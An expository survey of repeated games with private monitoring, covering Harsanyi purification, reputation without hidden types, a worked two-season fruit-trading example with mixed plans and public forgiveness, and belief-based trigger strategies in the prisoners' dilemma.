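# Reputation-based mixed equilibria in repeated games and their survival under private preferences

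## Repeated games, private signals and the purification of mixed strategies

A repeated game models a long relationship. The same players repeatedly play the same one-period game, called the stage game, and each can let today's choice depend on what happened before. Economists use such games to explain how people and firms who would cheat one another in a single encounter manage to cooperate over many, since a player who cheats gains today but loses later when the others respond.

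The explanation works only if the other players can tell what a player did. Often each of them sees only a different, noisy signal of it. A shop, for example, knows its own takings but not the discounts its rival gives. A player who is sure that everyone is cooperating will attribute a bad signal to chance and carry on as before, which removes the threat that was supposed to keep everyone cooperating. Randomising can restore that threat. If players sometimes defect, and those who defected then behave differently from those who did not, a bad signal helps predict how others will play and is worth acting on.

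Economists have built equilibria on this idea since the 1990s, but these equilibria have been doubted from the start because a player who randomises has to be indifferent between the actions. Real people are hardly ever exactly indifferent, since each has small private reasons to prefer one action. Game theorists therefore add such preferences to the model and check whether the equilibrium survives, a test they call purification.

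### The repeated prisoners' dilemma

The usual stage game is the prisoners' dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (Row's first, Column's second):

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −*l*, 1+*g* |
| **Row defects** | 1+*g*, −*l* | 0, 0 |

Both *g* and *l* are positive, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. It adds *g* against a cooperator and avoids a loss of *l* against a defector. Two players who meet only once will therefore both defect and earn 0, although both would earn 1 by cooperating.

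Repetition brings in the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit of payoff next period. Patient players have a δ close to 1. It is convenient to multiply the discounted sum of payoffs by 1 − δ, so that a player who earns 1 in every period has a total of exactly 1. On this scale a player's payoff from any period onwards is

(1 − δ) × (payoff this period) + δ × (continuation payoff),

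where the continuation payoff is the value of everything from the next period on.

Suppose the players can see each other's actions, and both follow a trigger strategy: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Cooperating is worth 1, while defecting brings (1 − δ)(1 + *g*) now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore holds as long as δ is at least *g*/(1 + *g*), which is one half when *g* = 1. The punishment is credible because, after a defection, each player expects the other to defect from then on, and the best reply to a defector is to defect. This argument requires both players to know that the switch to defection has happened.

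### Public and private monitoring

Collusion between firms is the most familiar case, and *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) compares two versions of it. Green and Porter (1984) analysed the version with public monitoring, in which firms cannot see their rivals' output but all see the market price. A low price may come from a firm that produced too much or from a shortfall in demand, and nobody can tell which. But because all the firms see the same price, they all know when a price war is due.

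In George Stigler's 1964 discussion of secret price cutting, by contrast, each firm sets a price that its rivals cannot see and learns about theirs only through its own sales. A firm whose sales drop may have lost customers to a secret discount or had a slow month, and its rivals do not see the drop. This is private monitoring, in which both the action (the price) and the signal (the sales) are hidden from the other side.

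Real cartels have faced this problem. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes the five producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, who colluded from the early 1990s until mid-1995. Sellers and industrial buyers usually negotiated prices privately, so neither prices nor sales were public. Each member therefore reported its sales every month to an employee of Ajinomoto, one of the five, who compiled a scorecard. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from those that had sold less. Some of the reports were false. Ajinomoto itself, for example, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, but the agreement was still largely successful.

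Talk of this kind makes private signals public, and theorists have shown that it can restore a great deal of cooperation. But competition law forbids it, which is one reason why *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2008) treats the case without communication as the important one. That case is also harder. A player's private history is the record of that player's own past actions and signals, and a strategy says what to do after each possible private history. The continuation strategy is what remains of the strategy after a particular history has occurred. Under private monitoring, players don't know each other's private histories, so they don't know for certain which continuation strategies the others are following. Each player has to infer them, and the inference soon becomes unwieldy. With two actions and two signals, a player has four possible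 private histories after one period and more than a million after ten.

How much a player can infer about what its rivals have seen depends on how closely their signals are correlated. If a general slump hits every firm's sales at once, a firm with a bad month can guess that its rivals had one too. This correlation brings the game closer to public monitoring. If each firm's customers come and go for unrelated reasons, then, given the prices, one firm's sales provide no information about another's. Such conditionally independent signals make cooperation hardest, because a firm with poor sales has no reason to think that its rivals have seen anything unusual or are preparing to respond. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the mathematical difficulty of the subject to this lack of common information.

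### The puzzle of exact odds

Randomising is a familiar part of game theory, and so is the discomfort with it. The following single-period game has no equilibrium in which both players choose an action for certain:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants the outcome to be Up and Left or Down and Right, and Column wants to avoid both. In every cell of the table, one player would gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. There is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises with odds that leave the other indifferent between their two actions. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row expects 2*q* from Up and 1 − *q* from Down, which are equal when *q* = 1/3. If Row plays Up with probability *p*, Column expects 1 − *p* from Left and *p* from Right, which are equal when *p* = 1/2.

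The equilibrium is easy to calculate, but the behaviour it requires is odd. Row is indifferent, so Row could play Up always, or never, and lose nothing. Row has to play Up with probability one half only because this keeps Column indifferent, which Row has no reason to care about. Row's own payoffs do not affect this probability. If Row's payoff at Up and Left rises from 2 to 5, Row still plays Up half the time, while Column reduces the probability of Left from a third to a sixth. People also do not seem to make choices by tossing weighted coins.

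### Harsanyi's answer

John Harsanyi proposed a solution in 1973 that treats the payoffs in the table as an approximation. In his account, each player also has a small private inclination towards one action or the other. Given that inclination, the player nearly always strictly prefers one action and takes it. The choice looks random to the opponent, who cannot see the inclination.

The game above shows how this produces the right odds. Add to Row's payoff from Up a shock that only Row sees, with every value between −η and η equally likely, and add an independent shock of the same kind to Column's payoff from Left. Row now plays Up whenever 2*q* plus the shock is greater than 1 − *q*, that is, whenever the shock is above 1 − 3*q*. The probability of that is

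*p* = 1/2 + (3*q* − 1)/(2η).

Column plays Left whenever 1 − *p* plus the shock is greater than *p*, that is, whenever the shock is above 2*p* − 1, and so

*q* = 1/2 − (2*p* − 1)/(2η).

These are two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

*q* = (1 + η²)/(3 + 2η²) and *p* = 1/2 + η/(2(3 + 2η²)).

At η = 0.1, Row plays Up with probability about 0.517 and Column plays Left with probability about 0.334. At η = 0.01, these probabilities are 0.502 and 0.333. As the shocks shrink, the probabilities approach one half and one third, their values in the original game.

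Neither player is aiming for these probabilities. If Row played Up exactly half the time, Column's choice would depend only on the shock, so Column would play Left half the time. With Left played that often, Up would be so attractive that Row would always play it, and Column would then switch to Right. The equilibrium probabilities are those at which these incentives balance. At η = 0.1, Row plays Up slightly more than half the time, which makes Left worse for Column by about 0.033. Column therefore plays Left only when the shock favours Left by more than 0.033, which happens about a third of the time. A tie requires a shock exactly at the cut-off, which has probability zero.

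Harsanyi proved that the same thing happens for every *regular* equilibrium of a finite game. An equilibrium is regular, roughly, if a small change in the payoffs moves it only a little and does not destroy it. (Formally, a certain determinant, computed from the equations that define the equilibrium, is not zero.) As independent, continuously distributed shocks shrink to zero, the games with shocks have equilibria that approach the original one, and in these almost every player has a strict best action. The limit does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so bell-shaped shocks would have led to the same one half and one third as the uniform shocks above.

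The theorem covers generic games. If the payoffs of a finite single-period game were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, all its equilibria would be regular with probability one. An exception is a game in which a player has two actions that are worth exactly the same whatever anyone else does. Every mixture of the two actions is then optimal for that player. But if one adds a shock to the payoff of one action that is positive half the time and negative half the time, the player chooses each action half the time, and no other mixture survives. In a single-period game, one can dismiss such an exact tie as a coincidence.

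### Ties that the strategies create

In each period of a repeated game, a player weighs the current payoff plus the continuation payoff, which depends on the other players' strategies. Whoever constructs an equilibrium can therefore choose those strategies to make the player indifferent between actions.

In the prisoners' dilemma, defecting against a cooperator brings an extra (1 − δ)*g* today. Suppose the opponent's strategy makes the continuation payoff higher after cooperation than after defection by exactly (1 − δ)*g*/δ. After discounting, this difference cancels the gain from defecting, so the player is indifferent. If *l* equals *g*, it also cancels the gain from defecting against a defector, so the player is indifferent whatever the opponent does. The player can then cooperate after one private history and defect after another without lowering their payoff, even though nothing in those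 histories is relevant to the choice. This kind of indifference does not require special values of *g*, *l* or δ, because the strategies adjust to them.

*A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) gives an example in which a chain store faces a new potential entrant in every period. If the entrant comes in, the store either accommodates it or fights. The store's payoff from accommodating is *c* higher than from fighting, but 1 lower than if the entrant had stayed out. Entrants profit if the store accommodates, lose if it fights, and see only what happened in the previous period.

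In one equilibrium, the store fights half the time, whatever has happened before. This leaves every entrant indifferent between entering and staying out, so entrants can condition their choice on what the store has done. They enter more often after it has accommodated than after it has fought, and the difference between the two probabilities is *c*/[δ(1 + *c*)], which makes the store indifferent between fighting and accommodating. With *c* = 1 and δ = 0.8, the difference is 0.625. Entrants might enter with probability 0 after a fight and 0.625 after an accommodation, or with probabilities 0.2 and 0.825. Any pair of probabilities with this difference works, so there is a continuum of such equilibria.

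Suppose each player receives a small payoff shock when choosing. The next entrant will see only the store's current action, so the store has no reason to base its choice on anything earlier. Because the shock gives it a strict preference, its choice does not depend on the past. An entrant therefore faces the same prospects whether the store fought or accommodated last time. The entrant also has a strict preference, so it behaves the same way in both cases. But if fighting does not deter the next entrant, the store has no reason to fight. When the shocks are small, the store always accommodates and entrants always enter. None of the equilibria in the continuum survives, however small the shocks are.

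Private shocks do not rule out randomising in repeated games. Bhaskar and colleagues study games in which one player moves at a time and memory is limited. In these games, the shocks eliminate behaviour that depends on parts of the past that do not affect present or future payoffs, but mixed equilibria without that dependence can survive. The argument does not extend to games with simultaneous moves, such as the prisoners' dilemma, because two players who react to the same past event can each give the other a reason to do so.

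Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't settle in general whether mixed equilibria of repeated games can be purified. Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, calls repeated games part of a popular but "measure-0" set of exceptions to the theorem. Each kind of equilibrium has to be checked separately, and the answer can depend on how the shocks are modelled. In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2008), each player receives a new shock in every period, independent of all the others. This is the natural extension of Harsanyi's idea, since the opponent could learn about a shock that lasted forever.

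Even in finite games, the distribution of payoff shocks can affect which equilibria survive when players move in turn. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, add independent shocks to the payoffs at every possible ending of a game. If each player moves at most once along any path and the payoffs are generic, only the backward-induction solution survives. If a player moves more than once, other equilibria may survive under some distributions of the shocks, because the opponent learns something from an unexpected first move about the mover's shocks, and so about the mover's next choice.

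### Two meanings of reputation

In ordinary use, a person's reputation is roughly what their past actions can reveal about their future behaviour. Economists use the word for two different things.

The older and better-known theory is about hidden types. In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, studied entry deterrence when there is a small probability that the incumbent is a type that always fights. An ordinary incumbent can then gain by fighting, because entrants may mistake it for that type. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, summarise the central result, which Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1989. If a patient player faces a series of short-lived opponents who see even a small chance that the player is committed to a particular action, then in every equilibrium the player earns at least nearly as much as by publicly committing to that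 action. A reputation in this sense is a belief about a fixed characteristic of the player. Such a reputation tends not to last under noisy monitoring, because the opponents eventually learn the player's true type, as Li and Pei report that Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004.

In equilibria with private monitoring, players can have reputations even if there are no hidden types and everyone knows that the others are ordinary payoff-maximisers. Players do not know what the others did, and therefore do not know which continuation strategy each is now following. Suppose that in some equilibrium a firm undercuts with probability one tenth, and that it keeps undercutting if it has done so and otherwise continues to hold its price. Suppose also that a rival's sales are poor nine times in ten after an undercut and one time in ten otherwise. A rival with poor sales should then believe with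 probability one half that the firm undercut and will do so again. This belief is the firm's reputation. It is about the strategy the firm's past actions have led it to follow, and the firm can influence it by what it does.

Payoff shocks are independent from one period to the next, so knowing that a firm was short of cash in March doesn't help its rival predict whether it will be short in April. The rival cares about a price cut, rather than the shock behind it, because in equilibrium a firm that has made one will behave differently afterwards. The shocks can still make the two ideas look alike, since a firm that cuts its price because it is short of cash this month may seem to be a "type" of firm.

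## How randomising makes a private signal informative: a game played twice

The simplest game in which a bad signal could matter has two periods, one in which a player can cheat and one in which the other can respond. Bhaskar and van Damme use such a game to explain why players who are sure of what the other will do ignore private signals, and how randomising gives them a reason to react.

Two traders, one with lychees and the other with mangoes, can exchange fruit in each of two seasons. Each season, they choose at the same time whether to send high-quality fruit (C), send low-quality fruit (D) or stay out of the market (E). Trading requires an investment beforehand, which a trader loses if the other stays out. The argument works for a range of payoffs, and those below keep the arithmetic simple. Each entry is the payoff of the trader who chooses the row.

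| | Other sends high quality (C) | Other sends low quality (D) | Other stays out (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Send high quality (C)** | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **Send low quality (D)** | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| **Stay out (E)** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

High quality costs the sender 1 more than low quality, so when the other trades, a trader always earns 1 more from D than from C. High-quality fruit spoils in transit with probability 0.05, independently for the two shipments, and then arrives as low quality. The 5 and the 6 in the table are averages that allow for this. Low-quality fruit always arrives as low quality. Each trader sees only the fruit that arrives, which is a good signal about what the other sent if it is high quality and a bad signal if it is low quality.

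Nobody sends high quality in the second season, because there is no later season in which to reward it. If both traders play D, each earns 3 and neither would gain by staying out. If both play E, each earns 1 and neither would gain by turning up alone. The final season therefore has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the traders can use the bad one as a threat. They would have no such threat in a prisoners' dilemma played twice, because the last period can only end in mutual defection. If a trader expects the other to play D with probability *q* and otherwise E, D is worth 3*q* and E is worth 1, so D is better when *q* is above 1/3.

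Wolitzky (2024) uses a similar example in *Lecture 8* of an MIT course. In that example, the second period stands for the whole future of a relationship, in which players may settle into a good pattern or a bad one, or fail to coordinate.

The best the traders can hope for is C in the first season and D in the second, which gives each of them 8. If each could see what the other had sent, they could achieve this by agreeing to stay out in the second season if either had cheated. A trader who cheated would then gain 1 in the first season and lose 2 in the second.

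### Why nobody acts on a bad signal

Suppose that both traders are certain to send high quality, and that each plans to play D after a good signal and E after a bad one. The lychee trader opens her delivery and finds poor mangoes. She knows that the mango trader's strategy is to send high quality, so she concludes that the mangoes spoiled on the way. The lychees she sent were good and arrived in good condition with probability 0.95, so the mango trader will play D with probability 0.95. Playing D is therefore worth 2.85 to the lychee trader, while staying out is worth 1, so she plays D just as she would have if the mangoes had arrived in good condition.

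The mango trader can predict this. If she never punishes, he can send low quality in the first season, save 1 and lose nothing later. She can do the same to him, so the plan fails. Any other pure strategy that starts with C fails too, because it would have to reward good signals and punish bad ones, and neither of them would carry out the punishment.

Better monitoring doesn't help. If only one shipment in a thousand spoiled, the lychee trader would be 99.9% sure that her partner was about to play D, and even less inclined to stay out. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, make the same point about infinitely repeated games, whose trigger strategies have no counterpart under private monitoring, however precise it is.

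The result does not depend on the details of the fruit trade. In Wolitzky's version, the first period is a prisoners' dilemma and the second a coordination game. He proves that if signals are conditionally independent and at least slightly noisy, both players defect in the first period of every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which any deviation makes a player worse off. Nobody randomises in a strict equilibrium, so players know each other's first action. Because signals are conditionally independent, a player's signal gives no information about what the other will do next. Each player's belief is the same after every signal, so their single best reply is too. First-period actions therefore don't affect second-period play, and both players defect in the first period. The trigger strategy is a strict equilibrium under perfect monitoring, but even the smallest amount of independent noise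 destroys it. Matsushima extended the argument to longer games in 1991.

The noise alone does not cause the problem. If both traders could see both deliveries, they could agree to play D in the second season if all the fruit had arrived in good condition and to stay out otherwise. Each would know what the other was about to do, and each would earn about 7.81. Accidental spoilage would sometimes make them stay out, but the expected loss from this approaches zero as spoilage becomes rare.

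Communication helped the lysine cartel, but phoning to complain would not help these traders. A complaint deters cheating only if it makes the second season worse for the cheat, and that would make it worse for the complainer too. If both stay out, her payoff also drops to 1. The lychee trader who received poor mangoes thinks that they spoiled and that her partner is probably satisfied with his lychees. She can expect about 2.9 from the second season if she says nothing, but only 1 if she complains. She therefore says nothing, so the threat of a complaint does not deter the mango trader from cheating.

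All of this assumes that players understand each other's strategies correctly. Jehiel and Samuelson drop that assumption in a model of an infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma, where players learn how opponents behave from a record of earlier games. The record lists everyone's actions but nobody's signals. Players sort past situations into a few broad classes, such as those with and without an earlier defection, and expect an opponent to cooperate at the average rate for the class. A player who reasons this way believes that defecting will in itself make the opponent less cooperative, although the opponent can react only to a noisy signal of the defection. This mistake can be enough to sustain cooperation, which otherwise requires a real possibility that the other player has defected.

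### A mixture of two plans

Let each trader now choose at random, before the first season, between two plans:

- The cooperative plan is to send C, then play D after a good signal and E after a bad one.
- The defecting plan is to send D, then play E.

If both traders follow the cooperative plan, each earns 5 in the first season. Both shipments arrive in good condition with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, in which case each trader earns 3 in the second season. With probability 0.05, a trader receives poor fruit, stays out and earns 1. In the remaining 0.0475 of cases, the trader receives good fruit and invests, but the partner receives poor fruit and stays out, so the trader earns 0. Each trader therefore earns 2.7575 on average in the second season and about 7.76 over both seasons.

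The other payoffs do not depend on chance. A cooperative trader who meets a defecting one earns 2 and receives poor fruit, then stays out and earns 1, for a total of 3. The defecting trader in the same match earns 6 and then 1. Two defecting traders each earn 3 and then 1.

| | Partner follows the cooperative plan | Partner follows the defecting plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative plan** | 7.76 | 3 |
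| **Defecting plan** | 7 | 4 |

The cooperative plan does better against a cooperative partner, and the defecting plan does better against a defecting one. If the partner cooperates with probability *x*, the two plans pay the same when

7.7575*x* + 3(1 − *x*) = 7*x* + 4(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 1/1.7575, or about 0.569.

Two traders could not both follow the cooperative plan for certain, although the table might suggest it. The table omits the option that ruled out the pure strategies, which is to send C and then play D whatever signal arrives. Against a partner who is certain to be cooperative, this yields 7.85, slightly more than the cooperative plan's 7.76. Against a partner who defects with probability 0.431, it yields only about 5.33, while both plans in the table yield 5.71. Ignoring bad signals does worse against the second partner because many of them are not accidents, as they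 always are with the first.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. Suppose a trader has sent C. If good fruit arrives, the partner must also have sent C, because poor fruit never arrives as good. The partner is then following the cooperative plan and will play D unless the trader's own shipment spoiled, so the probability of D is 0.95. If poor fruit arrives, the partner either sent good fruit that spoiled, which has probability 0.569 × 0.05 = 0.028, or sent poor fruit, which has probability 0.431. The probability that the partner is cooperative is therefore 0.028/(0.028 + 0.431), or about 0.06. A cooperative partner plays D only after a good signal, which has probability 0.95, so the probability of D is also about 0.06.

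The belief thus falls from 0.95 to 0.06, well below the critical value of 1/3. After a good signal, D is worth 2.85 and E is worth 1. After a bad one, D is worth only 0.18. The decision is even easier for a trader who sent low quality, because the partner certainly received poor fruit and will stay out under either plan. Everyone therefore strictly prefers to follow their plan in the second season. Staying out in the first season doesn't help either, because it yields a total of only 2.

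In this equilibrium, a trader who receives poor fruit stays out because the partner will probably stay out too, which would make investing a waste. A partner who knows it sent poor fruit stays out for a similar reason. Neither trader is punishing the other out of revenge or to keep a promise to be tough. Sending poor fruit therefore gives a trader a bad reputation even though there are no hidden types.

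Barton (2026), in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, a later version of *(Ab)using Indifference*, includes both parts of this in the definition of a belief-based equilibrium. In the first period in which players depart from their short-run best action, they must randomise, and what they do must affect their own later strategy. Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose the traders mixed between high and low quality but then played D in the second season regardless. A bad delivery would be good evidence of cheating, but a cheat and an honest trader would behave identically from then on, so their partner would have no reason to treat them differently.

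Both traders have to randomise. If the mango trader were certain to send high quality, the lychee trader would attribute poor mangoes to spoilage and never respond to them, so the mango trader would have no reason to send good ones. Wolitzky makes the general point that each player's mixing is typically needed to justify the other's.

Players randomise only in the first period and have strict preferences in the second. Bhaskar and van Damme argued that their equilibrium should therefore survive small private payoff shocks. Kandori's two-period example of 1991 also achieved some cooperation with private signals, but its players are indifferent in the second period and still choose differently after different histories.

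### What the defections cost

Each trader earns 4 + 3 × 0.569, or about 5.7, in this equilibrium, compared with 8 under full cooperation. Both traders send high quality only 32% of the time. One cheats the other 49% of the time, and both cheat the remaining 19%. The second season goes even worse because any cheating in the first leads both traders to stay out. They trade in the second season only 29% of the time.

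With these numbers, the traders would do better by sending low-quality fruit in both seasons, which is also an equilibrium and gives each of them a payoff of 6. The mixed equilibrium is better only if high quality is valuable enough. Suppose that receiving it were worth 1 more, so that mutual C gave 6 and cheating a cooperator gave 7. The odds would stay at 0.569, because a trader with a cooperative partner receives the extra 1 under either plan. The mixed equilibrium would then give about 6.3, compared with 6 for always sending low quality and 9 for full cooperation.

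Less spoilage leaves the traders worse off. As the noise disappears, with the other payoffs unchanged, the cooperative plan's payoff against itself rises from 7.76 to 8. The plan is then as attractive as defecting with fewer cooperative partners, so the probability of playing it that keeps traders indifferent falls from 0.569 to 0.5, and each trader's payoff falls from 5.7 to 5.5. The same odd logic applied in the single-period game with Row and Column, where a higher payoff for Row changed only Column's behaviour.

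Bhaskar and van Damme prove that when the signals are independent, no equilibrium of this game comes close to the efficient payoff, however small the noise. In an equilibrium that did, both traders would nearly always send C and play D after a good signal. Sending D saves 1, so everyone would cheat unless somebody punished bad signals. But a trader will punish a bad signal only if it suggests that the partner is about to stay out. It would not suggest this if the partner always sent C, or always continued with D after receiving good fruit. The partner must therefore sometimes follow a bad strategy, sending D and then staying out even after receiving good fruit.

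Even if the traders play this bad strategy with only a tiny probability, it keeps their payoff from being close to 8. Against a cooperative partner it yields 6 in the first season and 1 in the second, for a total of 7. Players who randomise must be indifferent between the strategies they use, so their other strategies also yield only about 7. In the paper's phrase, "cooperation requires defection", and the traders must be willing to defect.

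### Forgiving on sunny days

The argument suggests making the punishment milder. Cheating gains a trader 1, but the punishment lowers the trader's payoff by 2, because the second season is then worth 1 instead of 3. A punishment of just over 1 would be enough to deter cheating. The excess does nothing for cooperation and lowers the payoff of the defecting plan, which in turn lowers the payoffs of the other plans in the mixture.

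A trader cannot soften the punishment alone by tossing a coin after a bad signal, because staying out is strictly better at that point. A trader who turned up would probably find nobody there. The traders need to forgive at the same time, which they can do with a public randomisation device, a random event that both of them see and that has no other bearing on the game. For example, they could agree that if it is sunny between the two seasons, they will ignore what happened and both play D, and that otherwise they will follow their original plans.

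Let *m* be the probability of sun. A second season after cheating is now worth 3*m* + (1 − *m*), or 1 + 2*m*. Repeating the earlier calculation with this value gives a probability of cooperating of 0.569/(1 − *m*) and a payoff for each trader of 4 + 2*m* + 3*x*. The results below keep spoilage at 0.05.

| Probability of forgiveness | Probability of the cooperative plan | Payoff | After a bad signal and no sun, chance that the partner plays D |
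|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 5.71 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 6.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.35 | 0.88 | 7.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 7.65 | 0.45 (no equilibrium) |

Counterintuitively, more forgiveness leads to more cooperation. A milder punishment makes the defecting plan more attractive, so it takes a higher share of cooperative partners to make the two plans equally attractive again. Traders cheat less often, and they lose less when they do cheat or when fruit spoils.

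The last column shows the limit on forgiveness. As cheating becomes rarer, a bad signal is more likely to be an accident, and the chance that the partner will play D rises towards the critical value of 1/3. At a forgiveness probability of 0.40, it exceeds 1/3, so a trader with poor fruit would turn up to trade even when it rained, and the threat would be empty. The highest workable forgiveness probability at this level of spoilage is about 0.378, where the traders cooperate 92% of the time and earn 7.5. If only 1% of shipments spoil, they can forgive nearly half the time, cooperate 98% of the time and earn 7.9. As the noise vanishes, the payoff approaches the efficient 8, and the expected punishment approaches 1, which equals the gain from cheating.

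The weather has to turn after the traders have sent their first shipments and before they choose again. If they knew in advance that it would be sunny, they would know that nobody would punish them, and both would send poor fruit. In the published version of 2002, Bhaskar and van Damme extend the result to any finite number of repetitions. With accurate enough monitoring and a public random event at the end of each period, players can come close to the best equilibrium payoff available when they see each other's actions.

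### When the fruit spoils together

Traders don't need to randomise if their signals are correlated enough, for example because a heatwave can ruin both shipments. A lychee trader who received poor mangoes would still be sure that her partner had sent good ones, but she would suspect that her own lychees had spoiled too, and that he was about to stay out.

Bhaskar and van Damme measure the correlation between the signals with a number ρ between 0 and 1. It can be read as the probability that the two shipments share the same luck; otherwise each has its own. When ρ is 0 the signals are conditionally independent, and when it is 1 they are effectively public. If both traders have sent C and one receives poor fruit, the other has received good fruit with probability (1 − ρ)(1 − ε), where ε is the probability of spoilage. Staying out is the right response if that probability is no more than the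 critical value, 1/3. When spoilage is rare, ρ must therefore be about 2/3 or more.

At ρ = 2/3 and 5% spoilage, the cooperative plan is an equilibrium without any mixing. A trader with poor fruit expects the other to play D with probability 0.317, just low enough to make staying out worthwhile. Each trader earns about 7.85, and the shortfall from 8 disappears as the noise does. The required correlation is lower when trading is riskier, because traders then give up on each other more readily in the second season, which makes it easier to cooperate in the first. For example, if staying out paid 1.5 instead of 1, a trader would want to be at least 50% sure of the partner before investing, and a correlation of one half would be enough.

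At slightly lower correlations, cooperation can depend on enough noise. With ρ = 0.6 and the original payoffs, if spoilage is rare, a trader who receives poor fruit puts the probability that the partner received good fruit close to 0.4, and so ignores the bad signal. If a fifth of all shipments spoil, the partner's fruit is more likely to have spoiled too, and the probability drops to 0.32. The trader then stays out, so the threat works. The cooperative plan is an equilibrium for spoilage rates between about 17% and 36%. Above that range, spoilage disrupts the second season so often that good behaviour is no longer worthwhile.

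Very high correlation has been the more influential case because it connects private monitoring to the much better understood theory of public signals. *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 1999) shows that players can sustain a wide range of payoffs when their private signals are accurate and nearly identical. *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) confirms that strict equilibria from the public game carry over to nearby private ones if behaviour depends only on a limited number of recent signals. However, Wolitzky calls almost-public monitoring very special, and the shops and firms in Stigler's problem may not have it.

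Mixing works under weaker conditions. The equilibrium with two plans exists at any correlation short of perfect, including zero, if the noise is small enough. Barton describes it as a way for players to create the missing correlation themselves. In the original example, with independent spoilage and no forgiveness, a trader who plays D in the second season is 95% sure that the other will do the same. One who stays out after a bad signal is 94% sure of being right to do so, and one who stays out after cheating is certain. The two traders choose differently in that season only about 3% of the time, although they have observed nothing in common.

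## Cooperation without an end date: strategies that follow beliefs

The traders could threaten each other because their second season had a good equilibrium and a bad one. In a prisoners' dilemma with no fixed end, continued cooperation can serve as the reward and a switch to defection as the threat. The difficulty lies in the players' beliefs, because a trader drew only one inference from one signal, whereas a player here must stay confident enough to cooperate through every run of good signals, yet become suspicious enough to defect after a bad signal, whether it arrives in the second period or the two-hundredth.

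As Jehiel and Samuelson present it, Matsushima's 1991 result rests on three conditions: signals are independent, players use pure strategies, and a player who holds the same beliefs after two histories acts the same way after both. When all three hold, players can only repeat an equilibrium of the stage game, so cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma requires dropping at least one. Almost-public monitoring drops the first. Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, dropped the second and was the first to come close to full cooperation, though his proof covered only some prisoners' dilemmas. Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, extended it to all of them and gave the equilibrium a simpler form, which became standard with their 2002 journal article.

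### Two strategies and one number

Each player randomises only once, before the first period, choosing privately between the trigger strategy and permanent defection. A player who draws the trigger strategy cooperates until a bad signal arrives and defects from then on.

This keeps the inference problem small. A player may have over a million possible private histories after ten periods, but only two possible continuation strategies. A player following the trigger strategy continues with it after a good signal and switches to permanent defection after a bad one, and never switches back. A player can therefore summarise everything relevant about the opponent in one number, the opponent's reputation μ, which is the probability that the opponent is still following the trigger strategy.

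For example, suppose *g* = *l* = 1, so that cheating a cooperator raises a player's payoff from 1 to 2 and a player who is cheated loses 1. The discount factor is 0.6, and each player's signal is wrong with probability 0.02, independently of the other's. The table gives the row player's long-run payoff.

| | Opponent follows the trigger strategy | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger strategy** | 0.955 | −0.405 |
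| **Permanent defection** | 0.810 | 0 |

A permanent defector who meets a trigger player gains 2 in the first period, or 0.8 after multiplying by 1 − δ. The victim usually notices and defects from then on. With probability 0.02 the victim misses the defection and the defector can repeat it, which raises the total to 0.8/(1 − 0.6 × 0.02), or 0.810. Two trigger players earn 1 per period until one of them receives a false bad signal. That takes 25 periods on average, so at this discount factor the eventual collapse lowers their payoff only slightly.

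Write V<sub>CD</sub> for the payoff of the trigger strategy against permanent defection, and so on for the other three entries. The advantage of the trigger strategy over permanent defection is then

ΔV(μ) = μ(V<sub>CC</sub> − V<sub>DC</sub>) − (1 − μ)(V<sub>DD</sub> − V<sub>CD</sub>),

which is a straight line in μ. In the example it equals 0.145μ − 0.405(1 − μ), and it crosses zero at μ = 0.736. This is the cutoff belief, for which Bhaskar and Obara write π. A player who is more than 73.6% sure of the opponent prefers the trigger strategy, and a player who is less sure prefers to defect.

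The cutoff also gives the probability with which each player should initially choose the trigger strategy, 0.736. At that probability, the other player is indifferent between the trigger strategy and permanent defection, and so is willing to randomize. Each player's expected payoff therefore equals that of a permanent defector, who earns 0.810 against a trigger player and nothing against another defector. The average is 0.736 × 0.810, or about 0.596.

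### How signals move the belief

The belief changes in each period for two reasons. The player's signal is evidence about what the opponent has just done, and the opponent has also received a signal and may have switched to defection because of it.

Let ε be the probability that a given player receives a wrong signal while the other receives a correct one, and let ξ be the probability that both signals are wrong. If each signal is wrong independently with probability 0.02, ε is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and ξ is 0.0004. Bayes' rule gives a new belief for each combination of the player's own action and signal. The last two columns show the new beliefs for a player at the start of the game and for one with a long record of good signals.

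| Action and signal | New belief | From 0.736 | From 0.980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, good | μ(1 − 2ε − ξ) / [μ(1 − ε − ξ) + (1 − μ)(ε + ξ)] | 0.973 | 0.980 |
| Cooperate, bad | με / [μ(ε + ξ) + (1 − μ)(1 − ε − ξ)] | 0.053 | 0.485 |
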